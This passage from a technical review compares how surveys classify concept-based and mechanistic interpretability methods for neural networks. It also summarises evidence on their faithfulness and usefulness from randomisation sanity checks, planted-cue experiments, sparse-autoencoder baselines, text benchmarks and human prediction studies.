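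Similar models also have different labels. CBM-AUC and the model the table calls "Ante-hoc" both combine a concept bottleneck with a self-explaining neural network, but CBM-AUC is labelled global only, while "Ante-hoc" is labelled both local and global. LaBO and the label-free concept bottleneck model both get their concepts from GPT-3 and pass them to a linear layer, but only the label-free model is labelled local as well as global. The survey gives no rule for methods that can give both kinds of explanation, so the labels may follow what each original paper emphasised.

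All seven prototype models are labelled global only. ProtoPNet's prototypes are the same for every photograph, but it also maps their similarity to a new photograph, and that map explains a single prediction. Most of the other prototype models are variations on ProtoPNet, so the seven labels are closer to one decision than to seven independent ones.

The four methods that link concepts to units don't fit well into the survey's tables. The glossary defines "node" explanations separately from local and global ones, but the tables label methods only as "local", "global" or both. Network Dissection is therefore listed as global, although it doesn't explain predictions.

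In most of these cases, "global" seems to mean that the method uses the same concepts for all inputs. Nearly every concept method does this, since a concept generally has to apply to more than one input. The many global labels are therefore weak evidence that concept methods can't explain single predictions.

An error in a label can affect which method a user chooses. Suppose a hospital has an X-ray classifier that it can't modify and no labelled concepts, and a patient asks about their own result. The survey's questions lead the hospital to the category of discovered concepts, where only ICE and multi-dimensional concept discovery are labelled local. The hospital would overlook CRAFT, which could also explain the patient's X-ray.

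### What the tables leave out

The tables contain neither Concept Relevance Propagation nor Schrouff and colleagues' combination of TCAV with Integrated Gradients, two methods designed to connect local and global explanations. They also omit later methods that explain single images, such as Visual-TCAV, ConEx and Hide and Seek. The tables therefore probably understate the share of local methods.

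The field has also grown a great deal since the cut-off. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 104 papers on concept bottleneck models from 2020 to 2025, 83 of which appeared in 2024 or 2025. Poeta and colleagues discuss some later work on language models and image generators in a section on trends, but they don't classify it.

They acknowledge that including only peer-reviewed papers may exclude relevant unpublished work and negative results. This matters especially for research on language models, much of which appears on blogs and forums.

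Images also dominate the survey's tables, where 37 of the 42 entries can handle images and 30 handle only images. This affects the distinction between features and concepts, because individual pixels mean little, while columns in tabular data already have names. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the survey lists the dataset's own attributes as the concepts, so a score for one of these attributes is both a feature attribution and a concept explanation. A survey with more tabular models would contain many more such cases.

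*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* adopts the survey's category of symbolic concepts and treats concept attribution as feature attribution extended to variables that are not explicit in the data. On this view, the choice between features and concepts depends partly on how the data were recorded and does not affect how many predictions an explanation covers.

### Other ways to divide concept methods

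Four other surveys sort concept methods without making scope their main division either.

In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) divide concept methods by whether they look for a concept in a single neuron or in a whole layer. They place Network Dissection at the neuron level and TCAV at the layer level. Net2Vec appears under both because it extends Network Dissection but represents a concept with many units. They place concept bottleneck models at the layer level, even though each concept in these models has its own neuron. They seem to reserve the neuron level for post hoc methods, so their division mixes where a concept is located with when the network learned it.

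Their survey has the advantage of covering language as well as vision. In language research, the usual method is probing, which trains a classifier to predict a property, such as a sentence's tense, from a layer's activations. Probing is similar to the first step of TCAV and has the same weakness, which is that it can detect information the model never uses.

Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, cover only vision and sort methods by whether they represent a concept as a hidden unit, a vector, a prototype, a symbol in a reasoning system, or part of a hierarchy such as a tree. TCAV, ICE and the combination of TCAV with Integrated Gradients all fall in the vector group, whether their explanations are local or global. This grouping helps predict shared weaknesses, since a badly fitted CAV spoils a score for one photograph as much as a score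 for a class. But the group also includes CaCE, which edits or generates images and doesn't need a concept vector.

The survey separates how concepts are discovered from how they are represented, which makes sense because the same kind of vector can come from labelled pictures or from clustering. It also covers using concepts to improve models, such as training a network to stop relying on a shortcut.

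Knab and colleagues divide concept bottleneck models into an input module, a concept module, an output module and a training module. Within the concept module, they separate semantics (how concepts are chosen and defined) from grounding (how the model detects them in data). For example, a language model might generate "hooked beak" as a useful concept for parrots, while a separate image-and-text model is used to check whether a photograph shows one. If the model's explanation is wrong, the set of concepts may lack the right one, or the detector may have missed it. These errors need different repairs, so separating semantics from grounding is more informative than using a single category for "where concepts come from".

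The scheme also helps users ask about the scope of an explanation, which may describe the list of concepts shared by every input or the concept values for one input.

Sinha and Zhang organise their survey by risks and limitations. According to Knab and colleagues, the main ones are leakage, failure to locate concepts in the right part of an image, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. This structure may be more useful to someone auditing a model than a list of architectures. However, Sinha and Zhang define concept-based models as inherently explainable networks, which excludes ordinary networks explained with TCAV. Surveys therefore differ on whether "concept-based" includes post hoc methods.

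### Whether mechanistic interpretability belongs here

Sparse autoencoders have become a leading tool of mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field's aim as translating the computations inside neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. They classify it as a post hoc, model-specific approach within explainable AI. One of the field's main activities is finding circuits, small parts of a network whose connected features carry out a task.

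Reviews disagree about how this field relates to concept methods:

| | Probes for named concepts | Concept bottleneck models | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poeta and colleagues** | Concept-based | Concept-based | Can count as concept-based |
| **Sharkey and colleagues** | Mechanistic, concept-based branch | Interpretable by design | Mechanistic, reverse-engineering branch |
| **Barez and colleagues** | Concept-based | Concept-based | Mechanistic |

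Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concept-based interpretability from reverse engineering by where the search starts. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that represent it. In reverse engineering, they first split the network into parts, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then try to work out what each part does.

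The argument for reverse engineering is that networks often solve problems in ways nobody would think to test. For example, some image classifiers recognise certain fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms instead of carrying digits, and researchers understood this strategy only after reverse-engineering the network. But the argument doesn't distinguish sparse autoencoders from every concept method, because ACE, ICE and CRAFT also discover concepts that nobody named in advance.

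Searching for the best feature for a concept can nevertheless give a different pairing from searching for the best concept for a feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, which treats a concept as a set of data points and compares the sets people define with the sets a model induces.

Suppose 100 pictures show stripes, 60 of these are zebras, and one feature responds to exactly those 60. The score for a match between a concept and a feature is the number of pictures in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If no other feature matches "striped" better, an analyst who starts with that concept will choose this feature, with a score of 60/100, or 0.6. An analyst who starts with the feature will call it "zebra", with a score of 60/60, or 1. Both analysts measure the overlap correctly, but only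 "zebra" describes the feature accurately.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. They argue that most concept methods establish only correlations, but become mechanistic once researchers add an intervention, such as removing a concept's direction from the activations.

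This test is useful for checking individual claims but does not separate the two families of methods well. Canizales and colleagues pass it when they erase named concepts from a network's activations. A list of autoencoder features with the pictures that activate them fails it because it involves no intervention. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that many such features may be non-causal or illusory. The field also applies the test inconsistently. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term to the researcher Chris Olah and a series of posts that began in 2020, and notes that current work under this name rarely refers to causality.

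The main argument for treating sparse autoencoder features as concepts is that sparse autoencoders share the mathematics of dictionary learning with ACE and CRAFT. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) groups all three as concept-based methods for this reason. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottleneck models, which it describes as solving the same problem under different constraints.

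Researchers also combine the two approaches. The method in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) extracts concepts with a sparse autoencoder and trains a bottleneck layer to predict them. A sparse linear classifier then computes the class from the concept values. The sparse autoencoder is a mechanistic tool, but the finished model gives concept explanations in the usual sense.

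Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "concept". In their glossary, Poeta and colleagues require a concept to be understandable to people. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which may have no natural human description. An autoencoder feature that nobody can interpret could be a concept under this broader definition but not under the narrower one. The narrower definition is more useful for explaining a model to people. Circuits can show how features combine, which a list of concept contributions leaves out.

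Mechanistic interpretability doesn't have a single scope either. Sharkey and colleagues contrast local attribution, which explains why a model made a particular decision, with mechanistic work, which studies how a model solves a general class of problems. But Barez and colleagues report that most current methods for finding circuits in language models explain the generation of one specific token (a word or part of a word). Such a circuit is a local explanation, even if its features come from a dictionary that the autoencoder learned from millions of texts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use "scope" differently, to mean the part of the network under study, from a single neuron to a circuit. A study of one neuron across a whole dataset would have a narrow scope in their sense but a wide one in the usual sense.

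## Evidence from controlled tests on models

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network's prediction, so researchers can't check an explanation method's answers directly. But they can alter a network in a way that should change its explanations, or build a dataset whose rules determine what an accurate network must use. Every faithful method should pass these tests, so failing one is strong evidence against a method. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, because the method may still be wrong about an ordinary network trained on ordinary data.

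### Randomised networks

In the best-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. A heatmap that describes the network should then change. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes.

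The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers of the network were randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues found mixed results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The rank correlation between pixel scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so a black background scores zero whatever the weights are. A user who looks only at the bright spots could mistake a randomised network's heatmap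 for a trained network's.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled data, which is possible only by memorising it. Guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still traced the digits plausibly. If a heatmap of a CT scan looked the same after a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

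### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the principle but object to the choice of tasks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and the correct heatmap for a trained network also highlights it, so similar maps from the two networks don't show that the method's output doesn't depend on the network.

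They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the examples they show, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well. These examples show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network, but there are too few of them to establish how often it is right.

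Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test favours noisy methods. One of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used depends on how two heatmaps A and B vary together. Leaving out its small constants and a term for average brightness, it is

similarity = 2·cov(A, B) / (var(A) + var(B)).

If every map has a variance of 1 and the maps before and after randomisation have a covariance of 0.5, their similarity is 0.5. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of 0, so their similarity is 0, which counts as the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps to explain why they pass the test.

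A faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, even with random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers above the twelfth in a standard network, and the LRP heatmaps still highlighted the outline of a fish and ignored the lake. Many networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

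Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by replacing the highlighted regions of a photograph with blurred copies and tracking the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do poorly in the randomisation test, substantially outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Binder helped develop LRP and so has an interest in the result, but the argument about noise rests on arithmetic. The randomisation test can still catch a method that ignores the network altogether, but it is a poor way to rank methods that don't.

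### Planted cues

Researchers can also train a network to rely on a planted cue and check whether an attribution method reveals this. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, heatmaps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. A simple edge detector gave similar pictures. The presence of a watermark explained 39% of the variation in the edge detector's relative output at the watermark, compared with 45 to 67% for the five attribution methods.

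Clark and colleagues ran a second experiment using lightness, a cue that has no location. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on pictures where lightness was unrelated to the class. They trained other networks on pictures with lightness changes unrelated to the class, or with no changes. They then measured how much of the total importance each method gave to lightness rather than to hue or saturation.

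For four of the five methods, the share of the scores given to lightness rose in brightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. But for a network that associates darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles, a dark picture is just as informative as a bright one. The scores seem to have followed the size of the pixel values.

Deconvolution, the method on which guided backpropagation builds, was the exception. It gave lightness a larger share in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as a faithful method should. In the watermark experiment, however, Deconvolution barely distinguished networks that had learned to rely on the watermark from those that had only seen it often. Passing one test with a planted cue therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will pass another.

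Clark and colleagues knew which cue to measure, but a developer looking for shortcuts usually doesn't. Adebayo returned to this problem with other co-authors in a 2022 paper whose title states its conclusion, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. TCAV helps only if somebody already suspects the cue. Discovery methods and heatmaps don't require this suspicion, but a person still has to recognise the cue in their output.

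### Newer benchmarks for heatmaps

Most heatmap benchmarks delete or reveal pixels in order of importance and track the model's output, rather than planting a cue. Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx this way. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, points out that the results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the score tracked is for the predicted class or the correct one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore tests the measures on synthetic images, where the right map is known. Asking people to rate heatmaps would not solve the problem, because they may mark down a map that correctly shows a network relying on a spurious cue.

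Two studies of reliability appeared at the 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop, part of the CVPR conference in June 2026. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50, a vision transformer, and CLIP. They used 5,000 everyday photographs and ten collections of medical images, and averaged each method's rank over six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability.

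The best method depended on the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of an image, came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the vision transformer. Grad-CAM came first on the transformer and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the output falls, came first on CLIP. The version of CLIP in the study has the same architecture as the vision transformer, so the difference in their rankings probably comes from how the two models were trained.

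Kowsar and colleagues included a deliberately weak version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths. It came last overall on all three models, which suggests that the measures detect something real. Grad-CAM was the best method for ResNet-50 on everyday photographs, with an average rank of 2.67. But on CT scans with the same kind of network, its average rank was 7.78, worse than the random-path version's 6.50, so the photograph results would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a method for CT scans.

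The methods differed in stability by nearly a factor of ten, but hardly differed on one of the main measures of faithfulness. More stable methods were also not consistently more faithful, and they need not be, because an edge detector can be very stable without describing the network. The study has no known correct explanations to compare the methods against, and it covers only images that the models classified correctly. It can therefore show that the ranking of methods changes from one model to another, but not that the top method is faithful.

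Stability measures can also make a method that responds correctly look unstable, because the explanation should change when a small change to the image alters the prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, from the same workshop, count only image changes that leave the prediction the same.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which reports a negative result for heatmaps on detectors of AI-generated images, argues that a heatmap should have to beat the best trivial alternative instead of a random map. For instance, a map that always highlights the centre would often beat a random one because photographers tend to put their subject there. The negative result may be specific to this task, since signs of AI generation are spread through an image's texture. For models that classify objects, other researchers have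 found that several attribution methods beat a random baseline.

### Concept vectors on images with known rules

TCAV's developers tested whether its scores differ from chance, but a score that differs from chance can still be misleading. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) using Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain several shapes of various colours and textures. They chose which combinations make up a class, such as "striped triangles", so they know which concepts an accurate network needs.

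The first test compared layers of the same network. Each CAV belongs to one layer, and users often test only one layer. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although linear classifiers could identify shapes from either layer with over 93% accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, "striped" appeared to support "tiger" in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

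Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect only under very restrictive conditions. The computation between the layers must be linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. Otherwise, the effect of a step in the "striped" direction depends on where it starts. CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers agreed better than random directions did, but they may still capture different aspects of stripes.

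To see how often layers disagree, they take the share p of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs and compute

consistency = |2p − 1|.

Consistency is 0.5 if three out of four layers are above the average, and 0 if the layers split evenly. Mean consistency was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes of photographs. Complete disagreement was rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively, but consistency was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases. A TCAV result from a single layer is therefore usually typical of the network, but can't be relied on to be.

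The second problem is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also represents another. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape, yet TCAV also gave "red" a high score. When colour and shape were unrelated, TCAV gave high scores only to "striped" and "triangle".

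They argue that the network probably wasn't using colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This isn't conclusive, because every red shape in this version was a triangle, so redness could have raised the score for triangles without causing any errors on these images. Recolouring the triangles would settle the question, as it did for Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars. Either way, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become more similar, which makes it hard to tell the two concepts apart with TCAV alone.

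CAVs can also depend on position. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the resulting CAV represented stripes on the left. This is a defect if the user wants stripes in general, but Nicolson and colleagues also used it to test whether a network distinguishes between positions. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often didn't differ from chance, which correctly showed that the network treated the two positions differently.

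They then tried TCAV on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with an AUC of 0.91. When they contrasted pictures of a medical concept with random pictures, the linear classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when they replaced the random pictures with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. For possible shortcuts, such as a ruler in the picture, accuracy was 80 to 90%. In this case, TCAV is better suited to testing for a ruler than for the features that dermatologists care about.

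### The choice of examples and concepts

The photographs that define a concept matter as much as the layer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene.

One simple method predicts the network's output from the concepts in an image. With ADE20k, it explained "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", but with Pascal it gave "plaything" and "road". With *Network Dissection*, 60 of 123 units received very different labels with the two datasets. One was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs from the two datasets for each of 32 concepts. Their average cosine similarity was only about 0.08,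 so the vectors were nearly perpendicular, although both usually identified the concept well within their own dataset.

One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. They didn't report how much TCAV scores changed, and two quite different directions can give similar scores. The comparison therefore shows that the CAVs are unstable, but not how often a user would reach a different conclusion.

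Their second finding concerns which concepts an explanation may use. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. That is implausible if the objects are harder to recognise than the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this with average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is, where 100% is perfect:

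| | Precision |
|---|---|
| **"Bathroom"** | 43.3% |
| **"Toilet"** | 39.9% |
| **"Shower"** | 18.8% |
| **"Countertop"** | 12.6% |
| **"Bathtub"** | 11.1% |
| **"Screen door"** | 9.6% |

The median was 7.6% for concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the network had been trained to recognise the scenes, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers applied to the activations of a network trained for something else. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, which was trained on bird attributes, predicted them well. The finding is therefore more of a problem for post hoc methods, which have to extract concepts from a network that was not explicitly trained on them. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that easy recognition does not guarantee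 a correct explanation.

They also recruited 125 people online to use explanations with different numbers of concepts. Participants marked which concepts were present in a photograph, saw the resulting scores for four classes, and guessed which class the model had chosen. Another group saw example pictures of each class instead.

| | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
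|---|---|---|---|
| **8 concepts** | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| **16 concepts** | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| **32 concepts** | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| **Example pictures** | n/a | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Random guesses would be correct 25% of the time. Concepts were hardly better than example pictures and took longer to use, and individual results varied widely. When participants could choose the length of an explanation, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. This limit is based mainly on participants' preferences, since the share of correct guesses hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. It is far below the 1,197 concepts in *Network Dissection* or the 112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model.

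### Edited restaurant reviews

The effect of a concept is easier to check in text than in images, because people can rewrite a sentence more easily than they can remove the stripes from a photo of a zebra. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from restaurant reviews. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), which uses the benchmark, it began with 2,299 real reviews. People then edited these to change one aspect at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance), such as by making a positive comment about the food negative, which produced 15,089 texts in total. Five people rated each text from one to five stars, and five labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown.

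Suppose a model predicts 3.5 stars for "Delicious pasta, slow service" and 2 stars for "Tasteless pasta, slow service". The change in the food lowered the prediction by 1.5 stars. An explanation method that estimates the effect of this change should give −1.5, and CEBaB measures the estimate's error. Averaging such differences over many reviews gives the overall effect of food on the model's predictions, so CEBaB can test both local and global concept explanations with the same data.

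The test works on ordinary models, which is a considerable advantage over tests with artificial images. Researchers do not have to plant a cue or know in advance what the model has learned, because they can check an explanation against the model's own predictions for the two texts. But an edit may change more than the intended aspect, so the edited reviews are only approximate counterfactuals. For example, "tasteless" may sound angrier than "delicious" sounds pleased, and the model may respond to the tone. A method can also predict the size of an effect correctly without identifying how the model produces it.

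Edited texts are expensive to write, so *Causal Proxy Models* also considers using another real review with the desired combination of labels instead. The two reviews then differ in many other ways, so each comparison is less exact.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

As with heatmaps, a sparse autoencoder's features can look meaningful even if the model doesn't use them. Researchers often evaluate sparse autoencoders with SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, which tests, among other things, whether features match known concepts and whether changing them alters a model's answers. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder would do on such tests if important parts of it were random.

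In tests on artificial data with known feature directions, the number of directions an autoencoder recovered depended on its design and on how often each feature occurred. The data had 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a popular variant, recovered only three, although it captured about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43%, and all the designs found mainly the most common features.

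They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 500 million tokens of web text. In one baseline, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the directions were trained, but the encoder's weights, which largely determine which texts activate each feature, were random.

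The tests covered reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing. Reconstruction measures how much of the variance in the activations the autoencoder captures. For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate it. Probing checks how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. For editing, the researchers replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

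| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reconstruction** | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| **Interpretability** | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| **Probing** | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Editing** | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The reconstruction scores are for a different autoencoder design from the others. A dash marks a score that is left out here.

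The most damaging result comes from probing, where random directions did as well as trained ones. This is probably because some of the tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore little evidence that training found the model's own concepts.

For the other tests, Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. It relies largely on the "near random" directions, but a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, reconstruction and editing were clearly worse. Every baseline also had some trained parts. The results show that high scores need much less learning than researchers had assumed, but they don't show that the learning achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their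 study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

In *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. The autoencoders could still interpret the model, so features that people can label are not necessarily evidence of anything the model has learned.

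Researchers also evaluate sparse autoencoders by comparing them with other methods on practical tasks. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, does this for two tasks, detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' outputs. Korznikov and colleagues cite it among the studies in which sparse autoencoders underperformed.

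## Evidence from experiments with people

An explanation can pass every test on a model and still be useless to the person who reads it. In experiments with people, researchers measure whether participants like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the model, and whether they make better decisions with it. An explanation that does well on one of these measures often does not do well on the others.

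### Captions written into photographs

Kim and colleagues included an early experiment of this kind in their paper on TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of each. In one version the caption always named the object, so a network could learn to read the caption instead of recognising the object. In other versions they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They trained a separate network on each of four versions and tested all four on photographs without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have relied mainly on the picture.

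Fifty online workers then each judged one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. Each worker did six tasks, one for each pairing of the three classes with two saliency methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

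Workers correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one saliency method led them to the right answer, the other did not. Workers were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

No participant saw a TCAV score, so the experiment doesn't show that people do better with TCAV. Kim and colleagues instead compared the scores with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions, and the two agreed closely. People would probably have done well with a score that ranks "picture" above "caption", since it leaves little to interpret. It is also unclear whether the participants misread the saliency maps or the maps were misleading, as saliency maps were for Clark and colleagues' watermarks.

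### Predicting what a model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a more demanding test, based on the idea that people who understand a model should be able to predict its output for images they haven't seen. Participants studied five images with the model's prediction for each, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, since a heatmap could give the answer away. They did this three times, with new images to study in each round.

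One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model, to check whether just having something extra to look at made people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 30 per group in each of three scenarios:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model told them apart by the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The model distinguished two plant families that people without training can't easily tell apart.
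- **Foxes.** The model often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox scenarios, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting the model.

Fel, Picard and colleagues later put two concept methods, ACE and their own CRAFT, through the same test. One group saw CRAFT's concepts for the class together with heatmaps of where each concept appeared, and another saw the concepts alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds:

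| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| **Map made without the model** | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| **Plain gradient** | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| **SmoothGrad** | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| **Occlusion** | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| **Grad-CAM** | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| **ACE** | 71% | 79% | 47% |
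| **CRAFT, concepts only** | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| **CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps** | 94% | 86% | 52% |

Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for huskies and wolves. For leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. No heatmap helped with the foxes. The choice of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores in the husky scenario and 4% in the leaf scenario.

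Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps failed to help people. Heatmaps that did better on a standard deletion test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. Visual complexity didn't explain the failure either. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap might show that a fox's ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their width or their pointed tips.

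This cannot be the whole explanation, because concepts would then have helped with the foxes, and participants who saw CRAFT or ACE did no better than those who saw no explanation. People who see a cropped picture of an ear may still have to guess which property of the ear matters. The network's mistakes may also follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples.

### What concepts add to heatmaps

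In the husky scenario, participants who saw only CRAFT's concepts scored 85%, about as well as those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, who scored 82%. ACE also gives concepts for a whole class, but participants who saw its concepts scored only 71%. Scores therefore differed more between the two concept methods than between CRAFT and the best heatmap method.

Adding local heatmaps to CRAFT's class-level concepts raised accuracy by another 10 points for huskies and wolves, but made little difference for leaves or foxes. As in Schrouff and colleagues' zebra experiment, the best results came from explanations that were both local and global, but no group saw only the local ones.

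The CRAFT result calls for some caution because its developers ran the test themselves and took the heatmap scores from the earlier study instead of recruiting new groups for every method. The husky model is also unusually simple, since someone who notices that it relies on the background can predict nearly all of its outputs.

Presentation can also affect such comparisons. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar prediction test to compare a newer concept method with ACE and CRAFT, and shows every method's concepts as boxes on the image. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but participants don't see CRAFT's explanations in their usual form.

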